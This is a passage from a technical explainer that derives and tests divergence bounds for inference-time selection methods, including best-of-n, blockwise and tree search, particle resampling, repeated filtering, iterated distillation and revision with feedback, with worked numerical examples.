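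In experiments on mathematics and science problems, Liu and colleagues had a small model draft reasoning steps and a larger one help to evaluate them. Early stopping reduced the number of drafts to evaluate. Compared with a similar system based on soft best-of-n, it cut estimated computation by 14% to 39% with the Qwen2.5-Math models and by up to 45% with Qwen3, while average accuracy stayed within 0.8 percentage points. Liu and colleagues caution that when the reward model is flawed, converging faster to the tilted distribution can also mean over-optimizing faster.

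## Selecting block by block and searching a tree

Best-of-n selects among complete answers, but a system can also select while it writes. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) propose blockwise best-of-n in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. The base model writes n continuations of a fixed length, such as 16 tokens, and the system appends the highest-scoring one to the answer. It repeats this until a chosen block ends the answer. The scorer has to score unfinished text, so the researchers train it to predict the average final score if the base model wrote the rest. Users see the first words after one block instead of waiting for n full answers.

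Each block is one of n draws from the base model, given the text so far. By the single-step limit it therefore adds at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, whatever rule makes the choice. The chain rule adds up these contributions, weighting each block by the chance that the selected output gets that far. These chances sum to the average number of blocks, so

KL(P‖q) ≤ E[number of blocks] × (ln n − (n − 1)/n).

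Beirami and colleagues prove this bound, counting a partial last block as a whole one. The max-divergence limit is higher because each block can become n times as likely, so an output of b blocks can become nᵇ times as likely.

### Whose length counts

The expected number of blocks is an average over selected outputs, not over the base model's outputs. Suppose the base model ends its answer after each block with probability 1/2, and the scorer always ranks blocks that continue the answer above blocks that end it. With four candidates at each step, the answer ends only if all four end it, which has probability 1/16, so the average length rises from 2 blocks to 16.

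The limit for one choice among four is 0.64 nats, and the selected outputs average 16 blocks, so the bound is 16 × 0.64, or 10.2 nats. The true divergence is 7.35 nats if the scorer considers only whether a block ends the output. Using the base model's average length of two blocks would give 1.27 nats, which is below the true divergence and therefore not a valid bound. A developer should instead use the average length of the selected outputs, or the maximum length the system allows.

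### What the bound looks like in practice

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) reports this bound for a method called RMOD. Given several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, RMOD selects blocks to improve the one an answer serves worst. It sets the goals' weights using all the candidates together, so a block's score depends on the other candidates, but the bound still applies.

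Their base model was the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with answers of up to 256 tokens. The table compares selecting block by block, in 16-token blocks, with selecting once among whole answers. The reward is the lower of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

| Candidates | Bound, 16-token blocks | Bound, one choice | Reward, 16-token blocks | Reward, one choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
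| 2 | 2.87 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 9.43 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 18.11 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 27.73 | 1.84 | 1.27 | 0.80 |

Dividing the first bound by the second gives about 15 blocks per answer, close to the maximum of 16. The table uses the single-choice formula for whole answers. Son and colleagues list higher values, up to 3.02 nats, which would imply 1.6 blocks per answer even though a 256-token block should cover the whole answer.

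Choosing among four candidates per block gave a higher reward than choosing among 16 whole answers, but the bound was 9.4 nats instead of 1.84. A small n therefore doesn't mean that a blockwise system stays close to its base.

The true divergence may be much lower than 27.7 nats. Son and colleagues trained a model to imitate RMOD's answers and estimated its divergence from the base at 8.5 nats. According to a GPT-4o judge, the imitating model beat the base on the worse-served goal 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% for RMOD. This evidence is only suggestive because the model may not imitate RMOD fully.

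Mudgal and colleagues found a similar reduction in candidates when they rewarded long answers. Choosing among six candidates per block gave about the same length and divergence as choosing the best of 50 whole answers. The upper limit on divergence for the best of 50 is 2.93 nats, about the same as for six candidates per block over three blocks. On helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise selection improved answers substantially but did not match best-of-n at equal divergence.

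They also found that shorter blocks gave a worse trade-off between win rate and divergence. But they plotted the upper bound for blockwise selection, not the true divergence. Halving the block length roughly doubles that bound even if many of the extra choices change little, so the true trade-off may be better than the one they plotted.

In another experiment, they applied blockwise selection to a model that preference training had already moved 2.5 nats from the base model. Selection moved the outputs another 2.5 nats from the trained model, and they reported the total as about 5. KL divergences don't generally add. Suppose the base model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, the trained model gives it 10% of the time, and selection then always returns it. The two divergences are 0.14 and 2.30 nats, but the final distribution is 4.61 nats from the base. Limits on max-divergence can be added,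 and their sum is a valid limit on the total.

### Keeping several branches

Blockwise best-of-n commits to one block before it draws the next. Beam search keeps several partial answers, extends each, and prunes the results to a fixed number, the beam width. Beirami and colleagues compare blockwise selection to a simple beam search, but their bound does not cover a beam that keeps more than one branch.

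For example, suppose a system draws two first blocks, keeps both, draws two continuations of each, and returns the best of the four results. If the score depends only on the second block, the winning second block is the best of four, so the divergence can be 0.64 nats. Choosing between two candidates at each of the two blocks would limit the divergence to 2 × 0.193, or 0.39 nats. The chain rule still holds, but the tree search selects the second block from four candidates rather than two.

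A valid limit comes from counting copies. Let n₁ be the number of initial draws, and let n₂, n₃ and so on be the number of children that the system samples from each surviving partial answer at later levels. Take an output y made of three blocks. On average, n₁·q(y₁) of the initial draws match its first block. Each surviving match gets n₂ children, and each child matches the second block with probability q(y₂|y₁). The third level works the same way. The expected number of complete copies of y is therefore at most

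n₁ × n₂ × n₃ × q(y₁) × q(y₂|y₁) × q(y₃|y₁,y₂) = N·q(y), where N = n₁ × n₂ × n₃.

The search can return y only if it has drawn a copy of y, so P(y) ≤ N·q(y) and the max-divergence is at most ln N. Pruning only removes copies, so the bound still holds.

The KL divergence has a slightly lower limit. Imagine drawing the complete tree, with all N leaves, before the search begins. The search reveals part of this tree and returns one of its leaves. Let A be any set of outputs. Leaves that share a beginning tend to fall in A together or miss it together, so the chance that the whole tree misses A is at least (1 − q(A))ᴺ, its value for N independent draws. (The proof uses the fact that the average of an nth power is at least the nth power of the average.) Hence P(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − q(A))ᴺ, and the argument that made best-of-n the extreme case for a single choice gives

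KL(P‖q) ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N.

In the example with two first blocks, N is 4 and this limit is exact.

### An example with three levels

Suppose a search draws eight first blocks and keeps the best two. It draws four continuations of each, keeps the best two of those eight, again draws four continuations of each, and returns the best result. Then N = 8 × 4 × 4 = 128. The table below compares this search with three alternatives.

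| Procedure | Blocks drawn | Complete outputs | Max-divergence limit | KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 whole outputs | 24 | 8 | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Tree, keep one branch | 16 | 4 | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Tree, keep two branches | 24 | 8 | 4.85 | 3.86 |
| Tree, keep every branch | 168 | 128 | 4.85 | 3.86 |

The two-branch search draws as many blocks as best-of-8 and also completes eight outputs, but its max-divergence limit is 2.77 nats higher. A bound based only on the number of finished candidates would therefore be false. Suppose an output has three blocks, each with a base probability of 1%, and the scorer always ranks these blocks first. The base model writes this output once in a million attempts, best-of-8 returns it about eight times in a million, and the two-branch search returns it about 126 times in a million.

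With one branch, the chain rule applies, so the KL limit is the sum of the limits for choosing among 8, 4 and 4 candidates. Keeping a second branch raises this limit because later blocks can influence the choice of earlier ones.

### Uneven branching and look-ahead

Many searches spend more effort on some parts of the tree than on others. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) varies the beam width from block to block on a schedule. The count still works for a fixed schedule if it uses the number of children sampled at each level.

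If the number of children depends on how promising a partial answer looks, the count has to use the largest number any partial answer can get. Suppose a system draws one first block, then draws 100 continuations if the block looks promising, which happens 1% of the time, and one continuation otherwise. It draws 1.99 continuations on average, yet a rare ending to a promising start can become 100 times as likely. The earlier E[T] limit doesn't apply, because the first block is part of the output and also determines how many draws follow. The KL divergence is still at most 0.036 nats, since only 1% of outputs involve a choice.

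Other searches return to an earlier point and try again, so no branching number is fixed in advance, but a cap on the total number of draws is enough to bound them. Suppose a search draws at most 24 blocks and returns an output of three. Those three must come from the 24 draws, in the order they were drawn, so there are at most 2,024 ways to choose them. The blocks in each choice form a given output y with probability at most q(y), so no output can become more than 2,024 times as likely as under the base distribution, and the max-divergence is at most ln 2,024, or about 7.61 nats. A search gets close to this limit for a rare output if it redraws the first block until it matches that output's first block, then does the same for the second and third.

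Some systems judge a partial answer by letting the base model finish it several times and averaging the scores. If the system discards these completions, they make the score more informative but don't change the limit, because the chosen block is still one of n draws. If the system can return one of the completions, they count as children. With four candidate blocks and eight completions of each, a system that uses the completions only to pick a block is limited to 0.64 nats for that choice, while one that returns the best completion has N = 32 and a limit of 2.50 nats.

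### Resampling particles

Sequential Monte Carlo selects partial answers at random instead of always keeping the best. It starts with N partial answers, called particles, and weights each by its new score divided by its score before the latest block. It then draws N replacements in proportion to these weights, so high-weight particles tend to be copied and low-weight ones tend to disappear. The base model extends each replacement by a new block, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the system draws one particle in proportion to weight and returns it.

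Copies of one particle can fill all N places, so the counting bound is a factor of N per block. With 32 particles and ten blocks, the limit is 10 × ln 32, or about 34.7 nats.

A limit on the weights gives a better result. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, assume that a partial answer's score never rises or falls by more than a factor of L in one step. The most uneven case is then one particle with weight L and the rest with weight 1/L. The favored particle gets on average

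R = N·L²/(L² + N − 1)

copies. Repeating the copy count with this factor gives P(y) ≤ Rᵇ·q(y) for an output of b blocks. For L = 2 and 32 particles, R is 3.66, and the limit for ten blocks falls from 34.7 to 13.0 nats. R never exceeds L², so adding particles can't push the limit above 10 × ln 4, or 13.9 nats.

Published guarantees for this method bound how far its output distribution is from an ideal tilted distribution, which weights each complete output by its score, rather than how far it is from the base distribution. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that if the scorer predicts final scores perfectly, the total variation distance from the ideal is at most b√(C/N), where C is the largest factor by which the ideal raises the probability of any single block. An imperfect scorer adds further terms to the bound.

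For a pass/fail score, the ideal distribution is the one rejection sampling produces, so its KL divergence from the base stays at ln(1/p) however many blocks there are. If the particle method came close enough to the ideal, its outputs would have nearly the same limits. But with ten blocks, C = 2 and 32 particles, the guaranteed upper bound on the total variation distance between them is 2.5, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. Lowering the bound to 0.01 takes two million particles, and even then it can't closely limit the probability of events rarer than 1%. For a few dozen particles, the copy count gives a more useful bound.

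Golowich and colleagues also tested the method on mathematics problems from the MATH500 benchmark, using 32 particles and 100 runs per problem. On the vast majority of problems, it was at least as accurate as best-of-32. For this test, they returned the highest-scoring final particle instead of a random one, so the last factor in the count becomes N instead of R. In the ten-block example, that raises the limit from 13.0 to 15.1 nats.

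They then varied the scorer on ten problems and returned a random final particle. Scorers that matched the ideal partial answers less closely often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that these scorers removed wrong partial solutions more aggressively but also missed some correct ones. Distance from the ideal is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, and a developer has little reason to stay near the ideal just to make the theorem apply.

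### Sharper limits from the scorer

Adding up the limits for each block assumes that every choice can shift the outputs in the same direction as the last. A consistent scorer prevents this, because once selection has made a promising start more likely, selecting a good ending raises the output's probability only a little more.

Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, study rejection sampling at every generation step. They define the soft value v of a partial output as the logarithm of the average of e^(score) over the base model's completions. With exact soft values, each step multiplies the probability of a block by e^(v after − v before). When we multiply these factors together, the values in the middle cancel, leaving

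ln[P(y)/q(y)] = (score of y) − (soft value of the prompt).

If scores lie between −B and B, this is at most 2B, however many blocks the output has.

Real scorers only estimate the soft value. Suppose the estimate for a partial output can differ by up to ε from the value implied by the estimates one block later. Zhu and Lu call this kind of mismatch the Bellman error. The cancellation then leaves at most ε at each of the b − 1 intermediate points, so the limit becomes 2B + (b − 1)ε. With B = 1, b = 16 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 2.75 nats, compared with 32 from adding up the worst case for each block.

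Zhu and Lu show that when the Bellman error is at most about 1/b, sequential Monte Carlo can approximate the ideal in time that grows polynomially with the number of steps. They also prove that methods without any guidance on partial outputs can need exponential time.

Exact rejection can need up to e^(2B) draws per step on average. Madhow and colleagues learn from data when to accept more readily. This introduces an error at each step, and they prove that the total variation error of the final output is at most the sum of the average step errors. On a diffusion language model with a fixed prompt, their method matched the alignment of best-of-n with 20% to 40% fewer queries to the base model.

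Soft best-of-n also gives a sharper limit without requiring a consistent scorer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) applies the method to blocks of tokens and bounds the gap between the result and the ideal tilted distribution. For scores between 0 and 1, the earlier limit of β²/8 nats holds for each block, so by the chain rule the total distance from the base is at most β²/8 times the expected number of blocks. With β = 1 and 16 blocks, that is 2 nats for any number of candidates, compared with 29.4 nats for always taking the best of 16 candidates in each block.

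### Search that lists options instead of sampling them

All the counts above require the search to draw its candidates from the base distribution. Standard beam search instead compares possible next tokens directly, without random draws. At each depth, it keeps the B partial texts with the highest total log-probability (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). Game-playing programs and theorem provers often list every legal move rather than sampling.

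Such a search can include an option that the base model would almost never choose. If a program lists all legal moves and the base model gives one of them a probability of one in a billion, a scorer that rates this move highest can make the program play it every time. The max-divergence is then at least 20.7 nats, and the search's width and depth don't limit it. Listing only the 50 most likely tokens doesn't guarantee a useful bound, because the 50th may have a tiny probability.

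A deterministic search puts all its probability on one output y, so its KL divergence from the base distribution q is exactly −ln q(y), which is easy to compute from the model's token probabilities. For a 100-token text whose tokens each had probability 0.5, the divergence is about 69 nats. If the search is partly random, the average of −ln q(y) over returned outputs is an upper bound on the divergence, because the probability P(y) of returning y is at most 1.

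Removing duplicates can cause the same problem in a search that otherwise samples. Deleting repeated children is safe because it is a form of pruning, but redrawing until all the children are different is not safe. If the base model writes the same block 99.9% of the time, a search that requires two different blocks will need about 1,000 draws to find an alternative. It always finds one, so an alternative can become 1,000 times as likely. The count therefore has to include every draw, not only the two children the search lists.

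### When the limits are far too high

The block-by-block bound adds the same amount for every block, even though some blocks offer almost no choice. Suppose the base model writes one particular continuation 99% of the time, as it might in the middle of a standard phrase or a line of boilerplate code. Only 15% of best-of-16 batches then contain an alternative, and no scorer can move this block by more than 0.27 nats, compared with the 1.84 in the formula. If the scorer prefers the common continuation, the block adds at most 0.01 nats.

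A developer can account for this with the estimator of Beirami and colleagues from the section on ties. Given the text so far, each block is an ordinary best-of-n choice, and the developer can get the selected block's probability from the model. Summing the estimates over all blocks and averaging over many runs gives an upper bound that falls when blocks are predictable. This works for a system that keeps one block at each step, but not for a beam with several branches.

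The bound is also loose when the scorer doesn't distinguish between the candidates. Candidates for an early block of a solution may all score the same, and if the system breaks ties at random, its choice doesn't depend on the text. The entropy bound adds nothing for a block whose candidates all tie. But if the scorer adds random noise that separates 16 tied candidates and the system records only the final ranking, the bound increases by 2.77 nats, even though the choice still didn't depend on the text.

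The gap can be largest when only the final answer matters. For example, a search may make 15 choices among differently worded steps and then return yes or no. The bound on the full text is 27.5 nats. If the base model is right 60% of the time and the search raises this to 95%, the divergence between the distributions of final answers is 0.33 nats. Even a search that was always right would move that distribution by only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats.

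## Filtering repeatedly and retraining on what was kept

Many systems select more than once. A coding assistant may keep the programs that compile, then keep only those that also pass unit tests. A developer may train a model on selected answers and then select again from the new model. Each later round starts from what the previous round returned, so its base distribution is different, and the divergences from each round generally don't sum to the total divergence from the original base.

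### Two tests in a row

Suppose a system redraws until an output passes both test A and test B. Passing both is itself a single test, so by the formula for rejection sampling the KL divergence is ln[1/P(A and B)]. The probability of passing both is P(A) × P(B given A), so the total splits into two costs:

ln[1/P(A and B)] = ln[1/P(A)] + ln[1/P(B given A)].

The divergence added by the second filter is calculated from B's pass rate among outputs that have already passed A, which can differ greatly from B's pass rate on the original base. In each row below, A and B each pass 10% of the base model's outputs, so adding the divergences for each test applied alone to the base always gives 4.61 nats.

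| Second test | Outputs passing both | Pass rate among survivors | True total, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested: accepts everything the first accepted | 10% | 100% | 2.30 |
| Independent of the first | 1% | 10% | 4.61 |
| Conflicts with the first | 0.1% | 1% | 6.91 |

The two tests could conflict if the first accepts only answers under 50 words and the second accepts only answers that cite three sources. The sum then understates the total by 2.30 nats. If no output can pass both tests, the system never returns anything.

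The second test's pass rate must be measured on outputs that passed the first test, not on fresh outputs in a separate benchmark. An ordinary log gives the right rate if the second test runs only on those survivors. The order of the tests changes how the total splits between them but not the total itself, so a developer can start with the test that takes fewer resources.

Running the same test a second time doesn't move the distribution any further, because every survivor passes again. Outputs that passed by mistake also remain, and only a different test could catch them. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, human experts rechecked mathematical answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. They judged 28% of them wrong on problems where two attempts were enough to get both a pass and a failure, and 49% wrong on problems that took five to eight attempts.

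### Repeated rounds of best-of-n

Repeating best-of-n keeps moving the distribution. Suppose one round returns the best of n base outputs, and the next round returns the best of m outputs from the first round under the same score. The final output is the best of m groups of n, which is the best of all nm base outputs. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are therefore equivalent to best-of-1,024.

When no candidates tie, each round of best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from that round's base. The total divergence from the original base after several rounds is much larger.

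| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent to best of | Sum of single-round KL values | True KL from the original base | Max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.58 | 1.20 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.97 | 2.50 | 3.47 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.93 | 5.93 | 6.93 |

To see where the extra divergence comes from, let P₁ be the distribution after the first round and P₂ the distribution after the second. For every output, P₂(y)/q(y) equals P₂(y)/P₁(y) times P₁(y)/q(y). Taking logarithms and averaging over P₂ gives

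KL(P₂‖q) = KL(P₂‖P₁) + (average of ln[P₁(y)/q(y)] over outputs of P₂).

The last term averages log(P₁/q), as KL(P₁‖q) does, but over the outputs of the second round instead of the first. The second round raises the probability of the same high-scoring outputs as the first, so the average rises from 0.19 to 0.44 nats. After ten rounds, nearly all the surviving outputs are ones that the first round made almost twice as likely, and the first round's contribution is 0.692 nats, close to its maximum of ln 2.

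This problem doesn't arise with pass/fail tests, because the first test multiplies every survivor's probability by the same factor, 1/P(A), so the average is the same whichever survivors we average over.

The total can also be smaller than the sum. If the first round returns the higher-scoring of two outputs and the second returns the lower-scoring of two, the rounds partly cancel, and the result is 0.14 nats from the base, less than after the first round alone.

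### Why small steps can add up to a large one

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the divergence between the start and end of two steps can exceed the sum of the divergences of each step. For small steps, it behaves more like the square of a distance. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, find the exact worst case for normal distributions. If two successive steps have small divergences ε₁ and ε₂, the divergence from start to end can reach about ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), which is (√ε₁ + √ε₂)². Two equal steps can therefore give four times the divergence of one step. Ten equal shifts of a normal distribution's mean in the same direction give 100 times the divergence of one shift.

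Text doesn't follow a normal distribution, and for other distributions no formula based only on the KL divergences of the two stages can limit the total divergence from the base. Suppose a base model writes an answer once in a billion attempts. A first stage raises this to once in a thousand, which is a divergence of only 0.013 nats because the answer is still rare. A second stage always returns the answer, which adds a divergence of 6.91 nats relative to the first stage. The final divergence from the base is 20.7 nats, three times the sum of the two. Making the answer rarer under the base would raise the final divergence without limit while barely changing the first stage's divergence.

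### Rules that do hold

Bounds on max-divergence add across rounds. If the first round makes no output more than R₁ times as likely, and the second makes no output more than R₂ times as likely as it was after the first, then no output is more than R₁ × R₂ times as likely as under the original base distribution. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the argument extends to any number of rounds.

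The identity above then gives a rule for KL divergence. An average can't exceed the largest value, so its last term is at most the max-divergence of P₁ from q. With more rounds, the same argument gives

total KL ≤ KL of the last round + sum of the max-divergences of all earlier rounds.

*Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) proves a general version, in which the first term can be a Rényi divergence of any order above 1. The rule becomes the KL rule as the order falls to 1 and the max-divergence rule as it rises to infinity. In the one-in-a-billion example, the first stage has a max-divergence of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, and adding 6.91 gives exactly 20.7.

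For ten rounds of best-of-2, the KL rule gives a bound of 0.19 + 9 × 0.69 = 6.43 nats, half a nat above the true value. Counting draws gives a tighter bound. If every candidate in every round comes from rerunning the earlier rounds from scratch, the final output is selected from 1,024 independent base draws. The limit for picking one of N samples is then 5.93 nats, with N = 1,024, whatever scores the rounds use, even if one selects for accuracy and the next for brevity.

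The KL rule is more useful when a round has no fixed number of draws. Suppose a system takes the best of 16 outputs, runs a safety test on the winner, and starts again if the winner fails. If 10% of winners pass, the total KL divergence is at most ln 10 + ln 16, or 5.08 nats. The true value is 5.03 if the test passes only the highest-scoring tenth of winners. If the system instead tests first and takes the best of 16 passing outputs, and 10% of base outputs pass, the total is 2.30 + 1.84 = 4.14 nats when no scores tie.

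The KL terms do still add, by the chain rule, when selection is applied to successive blocks of one text. Choosing the better of two candidates for each of ten blocks gives a KL divergence of at most 1.93 nats, compared with 5.93 for ten rounds of selection on the whole text. The max-divergence limit is 6.93 nats in both cases.

The same contrast appears in *Renyi Differential Privacy*, which concerns data releases that must not reveal much about any one person. The bounds on privacy loss for two releases add, because an observer sees both, much as a reader sees both blocks. But when the underlying data change in two steps, the paper's guarantee for a single release weakens from ε to 3ε and holds at half the original order.

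### Training a model on what was kept

Running ten rounds of best-of-2 from scratch takes 1,024 draws per answer. Developers avoid this by training a new model, the student, to imitate the selected distribution. The student then produces such answers in one draw and can serve as the base for the next round.

The simplest method is to fine-tune on the kept outputs. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove that this minimizes KL(P‖S), where P is the selected distribution and S is the student. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) derives the same result for pass/fail filters. Shu and colleagues also show that each prompt counts in proportion to the average weight of its outputs, which for a filter is the pass rate. A prompt with a 90% pass rate therefore influences the student 90 times as much as one with a 1% pass rate, and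 the student may imitate its target poorly on hard prompts.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) trains a student to imitate best-of-n by reducing the divergence between the best-of-n distribution P and the student's distribution S in both directions. It reduces KL(P‖S) by fine-tuning the student on best-of-n winners, and KL(S‖P) by drawing answers from the student and rewarding each according to its quantile among the base model's answers. In a summarization task, weighting the two equally lowered both divergences, while using only one left the divergence in the other direction higher.

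The iterated version of BOND relies on the nm rule. In each round, the student learns to imitate best-of-2 from a reference model called the anchor, and the anchor is then updated to the student's current state. Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-n is equivalent to reinforcement learning that rewards the logarithm of the quantile, with a KL penalty of strength 1/(n − 1). Ten exact rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024, so they weaken the penalty relative to the original model from 1 to 1/1,023, even though the penalty relative to each round's own anchor stays at 1.

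Soft selection accumulates in the same way. If each round multiplies an output's probability by e^(score) and rescales, five rounds multiply it by e^(5 × score) and rescale. With base scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the divergences of each round from the previous one sum to 0.15 nats, but the final distribution diverges from the original base by 0.65 nats. Shu and colleagues identify this repeated update as policy mirror descent, a known optimization method, and show that imperfect training adds drift at every step.

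### Where repeated selection ends

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that exact best-of-n rounds, repeated forever, converge to the base distribution restricted to the highest-scoring outputs. As in rejection sampling, the divergence from the base distribution is the logarithm of one over those outputs' combined base probability. If the only top-scoring output is a long text with a base probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the divergence is about 115 nats.

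A common safeguard is to mix some of the original base back in after each round. Yang and colleagues analyze a version that takes a weighted average of the log-probabilities of the best-of-n distribution, the current model and the original base. A parameter β sets the pull toward the base. They prove that the process converges when the number of possible outputs is finite, but convergence doesn't guarantee that the result stays close to the base.

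The case without ties shows why. Every round then produces another best-of-N distribution, where N need not be a whole number. If η is the step size, one round changes N to

1 + [N(1 + η) − 1]/(1 + βη).

For β above 1, this settles at N = β/(β − 1). With β = 2 the process never goes beyond best-of-2, and with β = 1.1 it ends at best-of-11, which is 1.49 nats from the base. For β of 1 or less, the mixing slows the drift, but N still grows forever.

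Yang and colleagues' method, WIND, limits the divergence by replacing the logarithm of the win rate with the win rate itself. At the method's end point, an output's density ratio is e^(w/β)/Z, where w is its win rate against the end-point distribution and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since w lies between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1 and no ratio exceeds e^(1/β). Any distribution's average win rate against itself is 1/2, so the KL divergence is at most 1/(2β). With β = 0.1, the limits are 10 nats for max-divergence and 5 nats for KL, no matter how many rounds the developer runs. These limits assume exact updates, which no trained model achieves.

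### What an imperfect student loses

Best-of-2 can at most double the probability of an output, but a student trained to imitate best-of-2 has no such limit. Suppose the student samples from the selected distribution 99% of the time and otherwise writes one particular text that the base model produces once in a billion attempts. If P is the selected distribution and S is the student's, KL(P‖S) is only about 0.01 nats, so the training loss is within about 0.01 nats of its minimum. But the student is ten million times as likely as the base model to produce that text, which puts its max-divergence from the base at 16.1 nats, compared with at most 0.69 for best-of-2.

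The counting argument fails because the student generates new text from its own probabilities rather than returning one of a fixed number of base draws. Training changes those probabilities everywhere, including for texts that never appeared in the data.

A small KL(P‖S) still gives a weaker guarantee through Pinsker's inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës discuss. The probability of any event under P differs from its probability under S by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. At 0.01 nats, that is about 7 percentage points. This may be acceptable for a behavior that occurs half the time, but it is almost useless for one that should occur once in a million answers.

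The KL rule for successive rounds can cover a single round of training if we treat the student as the last step. It gives

KL(S‖q) ≤ KL(S‖P) + ln n.

This requires the divergence in the direction that ordinary fine-tuning does not minimize. BOND reduces and estimates the divergence in both directions, so it could provide that value. A second round is harder because the first student becomes an intermediate step, and the rule requires that student's max-divergence from the original base.

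Later selection can amplify the first student's mistakes. Suppose training error gives the student a one-in-a-million chance of writing a text that the original model would almost never write, and the scorer ranks that text highest. Ten further exact rounds of best-of-2 raise its probability to 0.1%, and twenty raise it to 65%.

*Shifted Composition III* (2024) has a rule that works even when density ratios have no finite maximum. If P₁ is the distribution before the last step and P₂ the one after it, then

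KL(P₂‖q) ≤ 2 × KL(P₂‖P₁) + ln[1 + χ²(P₁‖q)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the variance of the density ratio under the base. For ten exact rounds of best-of-2, with the first nine combined into P₁, this gives 5.93 nats and is almost exact. For a real student, someone has to establish that the chi-squared divergence is small, and the number of samples drawn no longer does that. Yang and colleagues simply assume a limit on the same quantity for every student when they prove that their practical algorithm converges.

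Limited data causes a different error, because a training set is one fixed batch of draws, while a selection procedure makes new draws for every user. Shu and colleagues point out that a dataset can't represent parts of the target that nobody sampled, and that training on it for longer doesn't help. If the stored answers cover 20% of the target's probability, the closest distribution that uses only those answers is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, from the target.

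*Whatever Remains Must Be True* warns that a student can overfit a finite pool. In the extreme case, it memorizes the one answer that selection kept for a prompt. If that answer has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5 under the base, the student is 69 nats from the base on that prompt, even if the answer came from best-of-2. The best-of-2 bound still holds on average over all possible training sets, but users get a model trained on only one of them.

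### Measuring the drift across rounds

Training removes the structural bound but lets a developer measure the divergence directly. A student is an ordinary language model, so the probability of each text it writes can be computed (for a reasoning model, the probability of the trace and answer together). A developer who has kept the original base model can estimate the student's KL divergence from it by averaging log density ratios over sampled texts. Measuring each student only against the previous one and adding up the results can badly understate the total, as it does for ten rounds of best-of-2. Even a correct estimate can miss texts too rare to appear in the sample.

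Sessa and colleagues measured the divergence from the original model while training Gemma 7B, Google's open model. With an anchor that gradually follows the student, the divergence rose roughly linearly with the reward. Exact theory predicts a similar shape, since each round of best-of-2 after the first few adds nearly 0.69 nats. When they moved the anchor in jumps every 50 training steps, the reward rose just as fast but the divergence rose significantly more. The divergence therefore depends on how the anchor moves as well as on the number of rounds.

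Other experiments added a penalty for moving away from the anchor. A stronger penalty slowed the movement away from the original model and could improve the reward at a given divergence. But because the anchor itself keeps moving, such a penalty does not limit how far the model can eventually move from the original.

Other studies of repeated training report performance instead of divergence. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares one round of fine-tuning on correct answers with three rounds, each sampling from the model produced by the previous round. The extra rounds added 3.2 percentage points on the main test, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 6.2, and almost nothing on problems unlike the training data. The three-round version also used more training steps, so fresh samples may not explain the whole gain. More rounds of selection do not reliably produce a better model. In Yang and colleagues'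 experiments with Llama-3-8B, three rounds of WIND raised the score on a conversation benchmark from 7.99 to 8.20, while the score for a variant of BOND fell from 7.86 to 7.78.

Repeatedly training a model on its own outputs need not cause the steady growth in a trait that repeated selection produces. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model over several cycles to prefer the latest model's answers to those of the initial model. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, traits such as misanthropy did not grow stronger. When training continued from the previous cycle, measured misalignment rose only very slightly. No scorer picked the most extreme answers in these experiments, so they provide little evidence about repeated best-of-n.

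## Revising an output after feedback

When a program fails a test, a coding assistant usually reads the result and rewrites the program instead of starting over. Later drafts therefore depend on how earlier ones did, so they are not draws from the base distribution. The number of drafts then no longer limits how far the final output can move from that distribution.

Suppose a program has ten on/off settings, only one combination works, and the base model sets each one at random. Each draft has a 1 in 1,024 chance of working, so ten independent drafts include a working program about 1% of the time. If a model instead revises a single draft ten times, and before each revision a test shows whether a different setting is right, the model can flip each wrong setting and the tenth revision always works. This makes a working program 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution, with only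 11 drafts. With 30 settings, 30 revisions still always produce a working program, while 30 independent drafts include one about three times in 100 million.

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, compared five independent answers with five successive attempts in which the model received feedback after each failure. On one set of domain-reasoning tasks, independent answers solved at most about 14% of the tasks, and revision solved up to 50%.

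### Counting bits of feedback

Call the model that rewrites the drafts the reviser, and suppose it receives b bits of feedback in total. A pass/fail result is one bit. Let R be the distribution of what the same reviser returns when every bit is a coin flip that has nothing to do with its drafts. Then for any set of outputs A,

P(A) ≤ 2ᵇ × R(A).

To prove this, list the 2ᵇ possible feedback strings. For each string f, let R_f(A) be the chance that the reviser ends in A if it receives f whatever it writes. In a real run, the feedback can be f and the output can fall in A only if the reviser's random choices lead to A when it receives f. The probability of both happening is therefore at most R_f(A). Adding up over all strings gives

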